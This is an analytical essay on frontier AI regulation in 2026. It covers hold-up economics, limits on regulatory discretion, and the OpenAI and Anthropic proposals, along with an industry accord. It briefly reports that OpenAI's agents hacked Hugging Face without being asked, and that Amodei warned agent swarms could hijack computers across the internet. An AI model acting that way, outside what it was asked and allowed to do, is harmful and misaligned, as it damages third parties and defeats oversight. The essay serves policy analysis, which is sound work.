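A regulator can issue binding rulings without a developer's consent, but developers' choices still affect how well the law works. "Accepting" a regulator with open-ended powers can mean supporting the law while a legislature debates it, staying in the market once it takes effect, or regarding the regulator's rulings as legitimate. A company can do any of these without the others. For example, it might lobby against a licensing bill, then comply in good faith for years after the bill passes.

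### What acceptance changes

Political support matters most before a law passes. Heavy industry opposition preceded the veto of California's SB 1047, but such opposition does not always stop a bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, and he signed it anyway. After a law passes, companies can still lobby over the regulator's budget and the wording of its rules, usually with less publicity.

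A legislature can infer little from a company's general support for regulation about which rulings the company would tolerate. Many AI leaders said in autumn 2026 that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI development, but AP found it unclear how much oversight their companies would accept.

A developer that finds the rulings intolerable can leave. *Radical Optionality* warns that overly restrictive rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. A company that wants American customers is unlikely to leave completely, since the state laws already reach foreign developers whose models people in the state can use. It could more plausibly move only its training abroad, or avoid a licence that applies on release by keeping its best model for internal use and selling only what the model produces.

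A developer sees a regulator as legitimate if it thinks the regulator was entitled to decide, even when it thinks the decision was wrong. Legitimacy mainly affects how candid the developer is with the regulator. Candour matters because a regulator learns much of what it knows about a model from the company that built it, and models become harder for outsiders to oversee as they become more capable.

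The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared code, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is uncertain. A company that trusts the regulator will tend to report doubtful cases, but if it expects to be punished for reporting, it will ask its lawyers whether it has to.

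### The argument for refusing

A developer could argue against accepting open-ended rulings like this:

1. Frontier models need large investments, and large investments need predictable rules.
2. Nobody can predict the rulings of a regulator whose standards change with the technology.
3. Once a developer has spent the money, the regulator can impose terms that the developer would have refused beforehand.
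4. A prudent developer therefore opposes the law, or invests somewhere else.

Economists call it "hold-up" when one party exploits money another has already spent. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace hold-up to investments that are worth much less outside one relationship, such as machine tools a supplier builds for a single customer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $500 million on a training run that produces a model worth $600 million. The regulator then demands safeguards that cost $300 million. The developer would not have started on those terms, because it loses $200 million overall. But it cannot get the $500 million back, so it complies, because releasing the model with the safeguards leaves it $300 million better off than abandoning it.

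The best evidence that this danger deters investment comes from utilities. *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (Spiller, 1992) describes how a government can take a utility's money without seizing anything. It waits until the utility has laid its cables, then holds its prices below what replacing the cables would cost, or threatens not to renew its licence. After independence in 1962, Jamaica's government told the telephone company that it wanted to renegotiate a licence due to expire in 1966 and would allow no more price increases. The company's owner stopped investing. The private company supplying electricity to La Paz, Bolivia, more or less stopped investing in 1984, six years before its licence ran out.

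*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Levy and Spiller concluded that long-term investment does not happen unless the government can credibly commit not to act arbitrarily. This supports the developer's argument, at least for telephone networks, but their other findings support it less.

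### What investors need to foresee

"Predictable rules" could mean several things. A developer starting a training run in February might want to know the outcome, meaning whether the regulator will let it release the model in June. It might settle for knowing the criteria, such as a test of whether the model helps non-experts make biological weapons. It might want to know the procedure, including who decides, by what date, and which court hears appeals. It might also want to know the worst case, which is the most it could lose from any ruling.

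Investors often commit money without being able to predict the outcome. Drug companies begin human trials knowing that most candidates never reach the market. They invest because they know roughly what evidence the FDA will want and how much they will lose if the drug fails.

The telecoms research suggests that limits on the regulator matter more than knowing its decisions in advance. Levy and Spiller found that many regulatory procedures could work if something restrained arbitrary action. Crocker and Masten write that private utilities kept investing only where the rules placed real limits on regulators, the political and legal system made those rules hard to change, and some institution enforced both the limits and the barriers to changing them. Even with all three conditions in place, a company would not know what price it will be allowed to charge in ten years. *The Institutions of Regulation*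 similarly concludes that detailed rules, such as those on pricing, show their effects only once limits on discretion are in place.

Britain is a partial exception even to this. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, reported that investment jumped although Britain had little experience of regulating utilities and gave companies no constitutional protection against official discretion. They credited the courts' tradition of upholding contracts and several weaker safeguards that reinforced one another. Costs and demand were also moving in the industry's favour, so investment might have risen even under worse institutions. Still, the British case counts against the claim that a prudent firm always refuses to accept rulings it cannot foresee.

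Private companies also sign contracts without knowing what they will have to do. *Regulation and Administered Contracts* (Goldberg 1976) treats regulation as a long-term contract that an agency administers on behalf of customers. Such contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every event that might occur over 20 years. Very detailed terms fit poorly once conditions change, and vague terms are easy to evade. Companies therefore often agree on how they will settle future terms, which Goldberg compared to writing a constitution for the relationship. He thought economists had overstated their case against regulation, because many of its problems come from the service itself and would arise under any long-term contract for it.

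Almost fifty years later, Dean Ball (2025) made the same comparison in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He likened the task to designing the US Constitution, which sets out processes for solving problems without specifying the solutions.

The analogy with contracts is limited because a developer doesn't consent to regulation. A company can refuse to sign an incomplete contract, and the other side can't change it alone, but a legislature can change a statute without the developer's agreement. The worst case therefore matters more than it would in a contract. Neither a clear procedure nor an independent regulator helps much if the decision can still be ruinous. Spiller warned that an independent agency with a vague mandate could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes.

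Independence does help with a different fear, that politicians will change course after an election. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, Gilardi (2005) found that European governments created many independent regulators from the 1980s on partly to make their promises to investors credible. Delegation can therefore make the rules more predictable for a developer than leaving them with politicians would.

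The developer's argument also assumes that refusing a regulator leaves it with predictable rules, but in 2026 developers without one still faced rulings they couldn't foresee and had no statute to cite against them. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that when the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific authority or concrete thresholds for blocking a release. Ball, who had advised the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The June order against two Anthropic models followed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in August the administration finalised a framework for frontier models that was voluntary only in name, and declined to publish it.

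### How exposed a developer's money is

Utilities are unusually easy to exploit because, as Spiller explained, their equipment has little use elsewhere and most of their customers are voters who benefit immediately from lower prices. Industries that export or own general-purpose equipment are harder to exploit.

Frontier AI is somewhere in between. A developer can use its chips to train another model or rent them out, and it can sell to customers in many countries. A safety regulator doesn't set prices, so it has less to gain politically from squeezing the company. But a developer can't recover the computing time spent on a finished training run, just as a company can't recover the cost of burying a cable. Crocker and Masten note that hold-up can be worse where the timing of performance matters, and a model loses much of its value if rivals release better ones while its release is delayed.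 An official could therefore extract large concessions, possibly unrelated to safety, just by threatening a few months' delay.

Frequent training runs give developers some protection against exploitative rulings. An AI regulator that exploits one training run could discourage the next within a year, whereas a government that underpays a water company may not see the pipes fail for decades. The prospect of discouraging training runs would not restrain an official who wanted less AI development.

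A statute can add to that protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that due process requires the government to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models. If Congress fixed that moment at the start of training, a developer that began in February would have a stronger claim to be judged by February's release conditions, or at least to a hearing before the regulator changed them. But the regulator may have changed the conditions because of a danger that nobody knew about in February. A rule protecting training runs already under way would therefore need an exception for serious new evidence, and developers would then worry about how officials used it.

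Companies can also hold up governments. In 1970 the city of Oakland, California, invited bids for a 15-year cable television contract. Crocker and Masten describe how the city and the winning bidder then fought over price, quality and timing, while the city was unable or unwilling to give the system to another operator. Later studies of cable contracts found that such behaviour was infrequent. Still, a government that came to depend on one developer's models could be similarly unable or unwilling to replace that developer when it needed to enforce a ruling.

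The danger behind the argument for refusing is real, but it does not follow that a prudent developer always refuses. Whether it refuses depends on what the regulator does for the developer, how often the regulator makes mistakes, and how much harm each mistake does.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. A developer plans a launch worth 100 if all goes well. Without a regulator, it faces a 15% chance of an accident that costs it 80. With a regulator, testing delays the launch, which costs it 5, but catches enough faults to cut that chance to 5%.

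| | No regulator | With a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the launch | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 5 |
| Expected cost of accidents | 15% of 80 = 12 | 5% of 80 = 4 |
| Expected value | 88 | 91 |

The regulator leaves the developer 3 better off, as long as it never blocks a safe model. Now suppose it sometimes does. If a wrongful block costs the developer the full 100, the expected cost of blocks is 100 times their probability, and the developer gains only if that probability is below 3%. (Allowing for the accident risk that a blocked launch avoids would raise the limit very slightly.)

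A 3% limit on wrongly blocked launches is not much use to a developer, because nobody could tell in advance whether a new agency would wrongly block 2% or 6%. A cautious company might well refuse to be bound by the agency's rulings.

But suppose the law made every block lapse after a short period unless the regulator produced further evidence, so that the developer lost only 25 from a wrongful block. The developer would then gain as long as the probability of a wrongful block was below 12%. Limiting the loss would let it tolerate four times as many mistakes, even though it could predict the regulator's decisions no better than before. It could also check this protection by reading the statute, whereas the regulator's error rate would only become clear after years of decisions.

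Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law as giving the evaluator no power to block a release and letting developers go ahead if the evaluator misses its deadline. On that reading, the blueprint goes a long way toward limiting wrongful blocks, but such limits also weaken justified ones. If a dangerous model goes on sale because officials ran out of time, the chance of an accident will not fall to 5%. A short block that officials can renew by showing evidence seems better than no power to block. Levy and Spiller found a similar drawback in telecoms, where a credible commitment to investors sometimes required inflexible rules.

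The result also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its model is. If the developer puts the chance of an accident without a regulator at 10% instead of 15%, having a regulator reduces its expected accident losses by only 4, and it loses 5 to delay. The developer would then refuse even a regulator that never made a mistake. Disputes that appear to be about unpredictable rulings may therefore be about the size of the risk.

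### When the rules also bind rivals

A developer that delays a launch on its own loses customers to competitors that don't. Suppose that 3 of the 5 units the developer loses from delay in the example come from a rival getting to market first. If the same tests also hold up the rival, the developer loses only 2 units from delay and is 6 units better off with the regulator, instead of 3. It could then tolerate a 6% chance of a wrongful block costing 100 units, or a 24% chance of one costing 25.

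A company may thus want a rule that it would be reluctant to adopt alone. OpenAI gave this reason for shared standards in November 2026, after pausing its most capable training in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This also helps to answer President Trump, who asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Those leaders need not expect to go bankrupt if the regulation slows their competitors too.

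A developer can accept standards more easily than orders, because standards bind its rivals too, while an order to suspend one company's model hands its customers to its rivals. A wrongful order might cost even more than the launch was worth. The risk of losing customers to rivals also gives a developer good grounds to demand that the regulator treat like cases alike. The argument is weaker where the law doesn't cover some rivals, for example because they are abroad or below its thresholds. A developer may also welcome a costly rule for the less attractive reason that smaller rivals can't afford it.

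### Objections to any such authority

Some critics would reject a licensing authority however carefully the law limited it. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a June 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments couldn't enforce a licence. Malicious developers would ignore it, and falling costs would soon put training within reach of too many people to police. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. The essay estimated that Falcon, then among the most capable open models, could be trained for less than $1 million. It argues that preventing unlicensed training would take drastic surveillance of data centres and unprecedented international cooperation, and would gain a few years at most.

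Costs have kept falling, and Ball expected any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a government could not keep licensing a fixed level of capability for long. But the objection is weaker against a licence that covers only the newest models, which few companies can afford to train, and Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that this might be more feasible. Delaying the spread of a capability by a few years can also be valuable. If a model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities, even a year before criminals have a similar one gives defenders time to fix many of them.

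Licensing could also entrench the leading companies. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that thousands of applications would come to rely on the same few models and share their security flaws, and that a handful of developers would gain too much influence over what people think and consider acceptable to say. This concern is in some tension with their first, because a licensing rule that nobody obeys can't protect incumbents. Both problems could still happen if law-abiding newcomers stayed out of the market while others ignored the rule.

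Legislatures can reduce this risk by putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act does, though they would have to keep the thresholds up to date. Ball pointed out that a threshold set at today's frontier will in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and founder of fast.ai, made a more fundamental objection in reply to the 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. He argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, any more than a manufacturer can make a computer that nobody can misuse. Regulators would therefore end up restricting the public to narrow services, while a few companies kept full access to the models and gained an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments. The licensing board would decide who could build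 the world's most powerful technology, and might itself become the most powerful group in the world. Howard preferred to regulate risky applications and leave development free, arguing that a model does no harm until somebody uses it.

The concentration that Howard feared can happen without licensing, because companies already keep their strongest models to themselves. In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard criticised Anthropic for using its own top model for frontier research while denying others that use. He still favoured opening up AI research over slowing it down. A regulator could worsen this imbalance by limiting who may train models, or reduce it by forcing companies to disclose what they use internally.

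The line between development and use has also become harder to draw. WLRN reported that in summer 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. When agents can do damage without a customer asking for it, regulating customers' applications is not enough. Howard could reply that a developer running its own agents is also using them, but a law based on that reply would have to regulate what happens inside the developer, which is much of what the licensing proposals would do.

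The worry about the board's own power is harder to dismiss. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would make this more difficult, though a hostile official could still punish a company by delaying decisions. But the White House's informal interventions in 2026 offered none of these safeguards. A legislature that refuses to create a regulator has to find another way to stop officials from privately pressuring developers.

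The trouble Carpenter and Ezell saw in defining the product also makes it hard to write a good approval test. Engineers can design crash tests because they know how cars crash, but people find new uses for a general-purpose model after its release. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe in general. It is a weaker argument against testing for a few catastrophic abilities, such as help with biological weapons, because the regulator knows what to look for even if its tests are imperfect.

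Most of these objections concern licences for models. They apply less to standards, and less again to a law that licenses only the auditors.

### Whether developers' acceptance should matter

The opposite complaint is that legislators should not care what developers will accept. Senator Elizabeth Warren told AP that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress had to legislate regardless of what technology companies wanted. Voters may agree, as Lau and colleagues cite a November 2026 exit poll in which more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

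The worked example supports this complaint in one respect, because it included only the developer's losses. Suppose the same accident also costs the public 400. Cutting its probability from 15% to 5% would save 48 in total, or 43 after the cost of delay. Even if a wrongful block destroyed the full value of 100, the regulator would be worth having as long as it wrongly blocked fewer than 43% of launches. That threshold would be lower if it included what customers lose when a useful model stays off the market. A developer that refused at 3% would be acting prudently for its shareholders, but its refusal would be a poor reason for a legislature to drop the law.

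Ball's proposal does depend on developers' acceptance. They could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. A developer that disliked the rulings could decline to join, which gives the overseers a strong reason to be reasonable. But the developers most likely to decline are those that underestimate their own risks, such as the one in the example that put its chance of an accident at 10%. The liability protection might persuade them to join, though this would be partly at the expense of people harmed by misuse, who would lose a claim against the developer.

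Legislators can deny developers a veto and still care about the effects of developers refusing to accept the regulator's rulings. A mandatory law can compel a company to file reports, but it is much worse at getting an engineer to mention a strange test result that no form covers. Limits on the burden a ruling can impose make the company less afraid of what the regulator will do with such information, so they are worth offering even to companies that would have to obey without them.

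## What the leading developers say they would accept

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan for a federal regulator, showing which future decisions would bind the company. Both accept mandatory testing by outsiders but disagree about what should happen when a model does badly. The other leading developers have committed to much less, at least in the voluntary accord that most of them signed with President Trump in September 2026.

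### OpenAI

OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, before public release. CAISI would test each model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish what the evaluators found and how it responded.

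Suppose the developer that started training in February finishes in June, and CAISI finds that its model gives too much help with biological weapons. CAISI's recommendations would be only guidance, so the developer could lawfully release the model unchanged if it published the finding and its response. Publication might embarrass the company and help somebody who later sued, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability.

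CAISI would also have a statutory deadline. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release without penalty. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, as it gains staff and money, and the evaluations would become mandatory only once CAISI could carry them out. That seems sensible for a young institution, but it means Congress could make the evaluations optional by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing any law.

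Many later decisions would still bind OpenAI. CAISI would certify outside assessors and write their methods, and developers above certain capability thresholds would have to give those assessors periodic access. The assessors would examine security, powerful models in internal use, and progress toward recursive self-improvement. The law would also need thresholds for when a new version of a model requires another evaluation. All of these rulings concern what a developer must test and disclose, and none could keep a finished model off the market.

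Government purchasing is a partial exception. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer whose evaluation ran late could apparently sell its model to the public but not to the government, unless another recognised evaluator had tested it.

OpenAI also asks Congress to displace state laws that address the same risks, which would free it from future rulings by New York's new office and from audits under Illinois law. The blueprint would require companies to report incidents only for deployed models, so an attack by agents that a company was running internally might not have to be reported. OpenAI advocated licences in 2023, but its 2026 blueprint accepts less outside control even though models are now much more capable.

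OpenAI's proposal of 30 November sounds stricter. It would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and the limits could move as safety methods and human capabilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing.

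OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested this measure, which captures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

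If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two words of a very short test, their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki's suggestion adds something the June blueprint lacked, a number that laboratories could all report on the same text. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time. But somebody would have to choose the text, keep it out of the training data and set a threshold score. Perplexity may also miss abilities that a model gains after its initial training, for example by learning to reason for longer. Other evaluations could catch some of these abilities, but the more evaluations a standard includes, the more it depends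 on somebody's judgement about how to weigh them.

OpenAI did not say who would make these decisions. If a public agency had to approve a developer's safeguards before the developer could pass a threshold, the agency would in effect have the power to license, which OpenAI denied CAISI in June. If the laboratories judged themselves or each other, the standards would bind only those that chose to take part. The statement allows either arrangement, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would now accept an outside veto.

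### Anthropic's June framework

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation and proposed the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Anthropic (2026) published the details in its Advanced AI Framework the same month.

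The framework covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if they have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. It would therefore cover laboratories that spend heavily on research but have no sales, which the FRONTIER Act largely does not cover.

These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publicly review it. A government agency would also be able to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this authority as going beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress. The company was less definite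 about how the authority should work. It offered legislators several options and suggested they could start with a lighter version.

In the main option, the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
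4. The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

Anthropic's menu of safeguards includes "cabined discretion", under which the agency may act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator reported that a model gives little help with biological weapons, and the agency's own scientists thought the evaluator was badly wrong, the agency could not seek a ban on that ground. The model would stay on sale unless the agency could show a listed violation, for instance that the evaluator had access to the model for only two days.

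This protects a developer from an agency that changes its mind about how much risk is tolerable. But the developer would still depend on the evaluator's judgement, which it also can't predict, and it could reduce that uncertainty by choosing a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. That would make the evaluations more trustworthy but their results harder for the developer to predict.

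The limit also leaves officials some discretion, because the framework does not define how qualified an evaluator must be or how much access it must have. An official who dislikes an evaluator's finding could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access instead. Anthropic also hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluations itself. If the enforcing agency did so, its own view of the risk could count as the fourth violation, and the limit would no longer restrain it.

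Legislators could also require the agency to go to court for any remedy, except when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A provisional order could then take effect at once, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. They could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and give developers expedited review in court. These provisions address the fear that officials will punish a company for its politics, and they limit how long a wrongful block can last.

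Anthropic's options are milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a developer could release its product without approval, and the fourth violation concerns models already deployed. The public might therefore be using a dangerous model before the agency had grounds to act. The draft bill Anthropic showed lawmakers in the autumn is even narrower in one respect, because only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

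### Amodei's essays on pacing

By September, Amodei wanted more than a check on dangerous releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

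The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents and help assess how its models were trained, but their role did not include stopping a training run. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

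Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to legislation and set out five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as before commercial release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
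3. Every frontier company must give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, it must wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially.
5. The government can block training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

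These principles would bind Anthropic to more future decisions than its June framework, where the remedies applied to deployment. An agency could stop a training run in April because of a danger nobody had foreseen in February. The principles also drop the closed list of violations. Amodei would let the government block whatever presents an "unacceptable risk", but only through a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary and secretive decisions. This is an early outline, and Anthropic may still want June's safeguards to apply. Without them, the agency would act on its own view of the risk, which cabined discretion would forbid.

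An agency must still make judgement calls even when a good process requires it to explain them. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supported giving the government the power to block but thought contested judgement calls were unavoidable because people still know so little about assessing these risks. Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would be easier to predict than a ruling on whether safeguards are good enough, because a company can count its own computing use.

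The initial waiting period is predictable. If a model finished training on 1 June, a 60-day wait would end on 31 July and a 90-day wait on 30 August, and the company could plan around either date. But the agency could extend the wait, and the essay's proposal sets no upper limit. If the wait were extended to a year, a developer couldn't use its best model for capabilities research during that time, and rivals might have caught up by the end of it. A legislature could keep most of the benefit by letting the agency extend the wait once, for a fixed period, and requiring new evidence for anything longer.

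Lifland's group modeled the rule as a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027. It estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the period Amodei named would slow AI development only modestly, so an agency that wanted a large effect would have to use its power to extend the wait.

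Amodei also differs from OpenAI on state law. In passages quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and argued that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic had already said in June that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. A developer that accepts these terms also accepts later decisions by state legislatures and juries, which are among the hardest to foresee.

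### The September accord and the other developers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, and no court could enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

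Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it again, and a board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves.

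*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing yourself. That seems a fair description of who decides. A company that signed has not agreed to accept any outside body's future rulings, since it can choose its auditor and decide what to do about the audit. But the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a line from the accord saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them as they stand would produce something close to the Illinois audit requirement, with an added duty for the board.

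The leaders of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also commented publicly, but their comments reveal little about which rulings they would accept. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. Musk replied "Dario is right" to the September essay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing is needed and promised to admit embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Musk's nor Altman's reply fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who has proposed a standards body for the industry, also expressed support. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI are less detailed than Amodei's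 and set fewer explicit limits.

### Words and conduct

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period it wants Congress to impose. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei says even a short delay stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and the company may lengthen the period. Mathematician Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the offer to driving at 85 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

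The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is evidence that voluntary commitments will fall well short of what the same companies say they would accept as law. It isn't good evidence of hypocrisy, because one would expect such a gap from a company whose rivals don't have to wait at all.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In recent months it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay probably does little to slow AI development. Lifland's group estimated that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which the group thought was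 a slight underestimate.

Critics attribute Anthropic's proposals to self-interest. When the company published its June framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* made the marketing accusation after the November essay, which appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. New Claude models had gone on sale ten days before the listing, so the slowdown had not delayed the products that were earning money. The blog also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay, because the company's documents were the only source for both the old date and the new one. It accepted that there had probably been some delay, since Anthropic had disclosed one in its share prospectus,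 where a false statement carries legal risk.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The content of the proposals partly supports him. The framework exempts small companies, and a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask to remain exposed to state laws and lawsuits. The waiting period is harder to interpret because Amodei's wording could mean two things. If it applies to models that are significantly better than anything else available, it mainly slows the leader. If it applies whenever a company's new model is significantly better than its previous one, it also slows the companies trying to catch up, and the leader keeps its advantage.

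Embedded evaluators could settle some of these disputes, because they could see whether a training run had really stopped. Anthropic agreed in October to be assessed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. However, thezvi thinks the laboratories have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The same writer doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that wants to game them, and notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy.

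OpenAI's conduct is similarly mixed. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, and Altman's promise on evaluators matched Anthropic's. But the company did not report the RubyGems incident under the EU's rules, where the scope of the reporting duty was uncertain. If it read that duty narrowly, it may read future duties the same way.

None of these companies has yet been subject to a binding federal ruling of this kind, and President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown. As long as a law authorizing such rulings looks unlikely, a company risks little by offering to obey it. These positions will be more informative once Congress takes up a bill that could pass, because the companies will then have to say which clauses they would oppose.

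| Company and date | Who sets standards | Who can block | Limits on discretion it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI, for testing and assessment | Nobody outside the company | Recommendations only; a deadline, after which release is lawful; no state laws on the same risks |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Not named | Not named | Consistent application; room for different technical approaches |
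| Anthropic, June 2026 | Congress, with an agency updating the details | An agency, possibly only through a court | A menu including action only on listed violations, equal treatment and fast court review |
| Anthropic (Amodei), November 2026 | Not settled; a qualified agency could extend the waiting period | The government, including for training and internal use | A well-defined administrative process |
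| Google, Meta and xAI, in the September 2026 accord | The companies together | Nobody outside the company | None, because the accord gives no outsider any power |

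## Earlier cases of parties bound by decisions not yet made

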